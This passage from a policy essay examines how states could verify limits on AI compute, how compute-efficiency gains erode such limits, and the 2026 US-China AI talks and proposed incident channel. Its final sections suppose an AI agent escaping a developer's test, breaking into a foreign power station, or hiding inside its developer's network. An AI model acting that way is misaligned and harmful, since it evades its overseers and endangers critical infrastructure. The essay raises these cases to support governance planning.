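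Inspectors might also look for patterns in the traffic between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can answer customers' questions on its own. Limiting the connections between groups would therefore slow large training runs while allowing ordinary business to continue. But this distinction is becoming less reliable, because in reinforcement learning a model generates huge numbers of answers, and much of this looks like serving customers.

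Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. A state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected, so each could have some flaws. They conclude that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test some of the technology.

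*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from the problem that states may refuse agreements they would otherwise want if they can't tell whether others are complying. It examines several possible agreements and how governments could verify each one. Starting with the agreement is sensible because the amount of checking needed depends on what states have promised. Verifying a rule that companies must test models before releasing them requires far less access than verifying a ban on large training runs.

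Monitoring can also help an attacker. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often reject agreements because checks thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal their weaknesses. An inspector in a data centre could learn how a company trains its models, or note where a missile would do the most damage. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage want some of that exposure because the threat of sabotage depends on it, but it could make governments less willing to accept inspectors.

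The results of the race models and the need for secrecy both favour an agreement under which monitors learn whether a country has kept its promise, but as little as possible about how capable it is. A sealed device that reports only whether a training run exceeded the limit would come close to this. But both countries would have to trust the device, and each would suspect one that the other had built. They could design it together and let each side take apart some randomly chosen copies.

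### How long a limit on compute would last

Every check based on chips becomes less effective as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012.

Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, and monitors can reliably find any site with more than 10,000. If the compute needed halves about every eight months, the run would fit below the threshold after about 27 months. The halving time could plausibly be anything from 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of about 17 to 47 months. If AI sped up research into more efficient training and the compute needed halved every two months, the run would fit below the threshold in less than seven months.

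The limit would itself slow this kind of progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. It is hard to know by how much, because some improvements come from experiments on small models, which many laboratories and universities could still run, while others can be shown to work only at large scale.

Governments could also lower the threshold over time, but they would have to watch many more people. A draft treaty that MIRI published in 2025 would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit in a single server rack, and would restrict research that makes training more efficient. A government can find a building that uses as much power as 100,000 homes without disturbing anyone else, but finding every such rack and deciding which research papers are illegal would require much more control over universities and ordinary companies.

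Monitors would also have to track chips abroad. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Inspectors who visited only registered sites inside China would have missed almost two fifths of the country's advanced compute. The American restrictions of November 2026 may reduce both shares, but they may also give Chinese companies more reason to hide the chips they have left.

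A limit that lasts only two or three years could still be worth having if researchers used the time well. It could also give governments time to build better monitoring methods before the old ones failed, but a country would be mistaken to expect it to last for ever.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks but not about inspecting each other's programmes. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the United States would gain by learning more about China's advances and weaknesses. That information is mostly about capability, so it might do more to help the United States than to help the two countries slow down.

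The dialogue formally began during trade negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in 华尔街见闻's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). The two sides held a first exchange on risks and benefits, agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, and planned to meet again by the end of November.

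It helps that Bessent and He meet often and can speak for their presidents on economic matters, but this arrangement also ties AI safety to disputes about tariffs and chips. They extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027, and the safety talks could suffer if the truce collapses. In nuclear arms control, by contrast, both the United States and the Soviet Union had specialist negotiators by the late 1960s.

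The two governments described the September agreement in almost identical terms, except that the White House wrote of "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote of AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They differ more on where the talks should lead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The United States, at least, would therefore oppose inspections run by an international agency.

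Trump and Xi met at that summit on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The clearest result was their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent described it on television, but VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included it.

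That understanding would be very hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds would satisfy a loose definition of human involvement, and no satellite could distinguish him from one who thinks carefully. The promise may still be useful, because neither president wants a machine to start a war by mistake, so each has his own reasons to keep it.

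Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. Comparing tests would help each country understand what the other considers dangerous, without requiring either to reveal its best model. But it wouldn't show whether either country had stopped anything, since neither has promised to.

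### What an incident channel needs

The proposed channel would deal with accidents. An AI agent that escaped from a company's test and broke into a foreign power station could look like an attack by a government, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably trigger a warning. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

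Triolo thinks both governments would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Otherwise officials in Washington might learn about an escaped agent from the news, as their counterparts in Beijing would. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for alerts and employ technical staff who could judge what had happened. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

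The superpowers settled some of these questions for nuclear weapons in 1971. They agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange such messages at any hour. Neither agreement limited weapons, and the channels were useful even when relations were poor.

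A government may prefer to keep an accident secret, because reporting it means admitting that it lost control and perhaps revealing what its systems can do. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for almost three days. It made a brief announcement only after radiation alarms sounded at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Within five months, governments negotiated a treaty that requires countries to report nuclear accidents whose effects might cross a border.

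Other countries would not always be able to detect an AI accident that way. An agent that attacked foreign computers would probably leave traces on them. But if a system escaped its developer's control and stayed inside the developer's network, other countries might learn of it only if someone at the developer chose to tell them.
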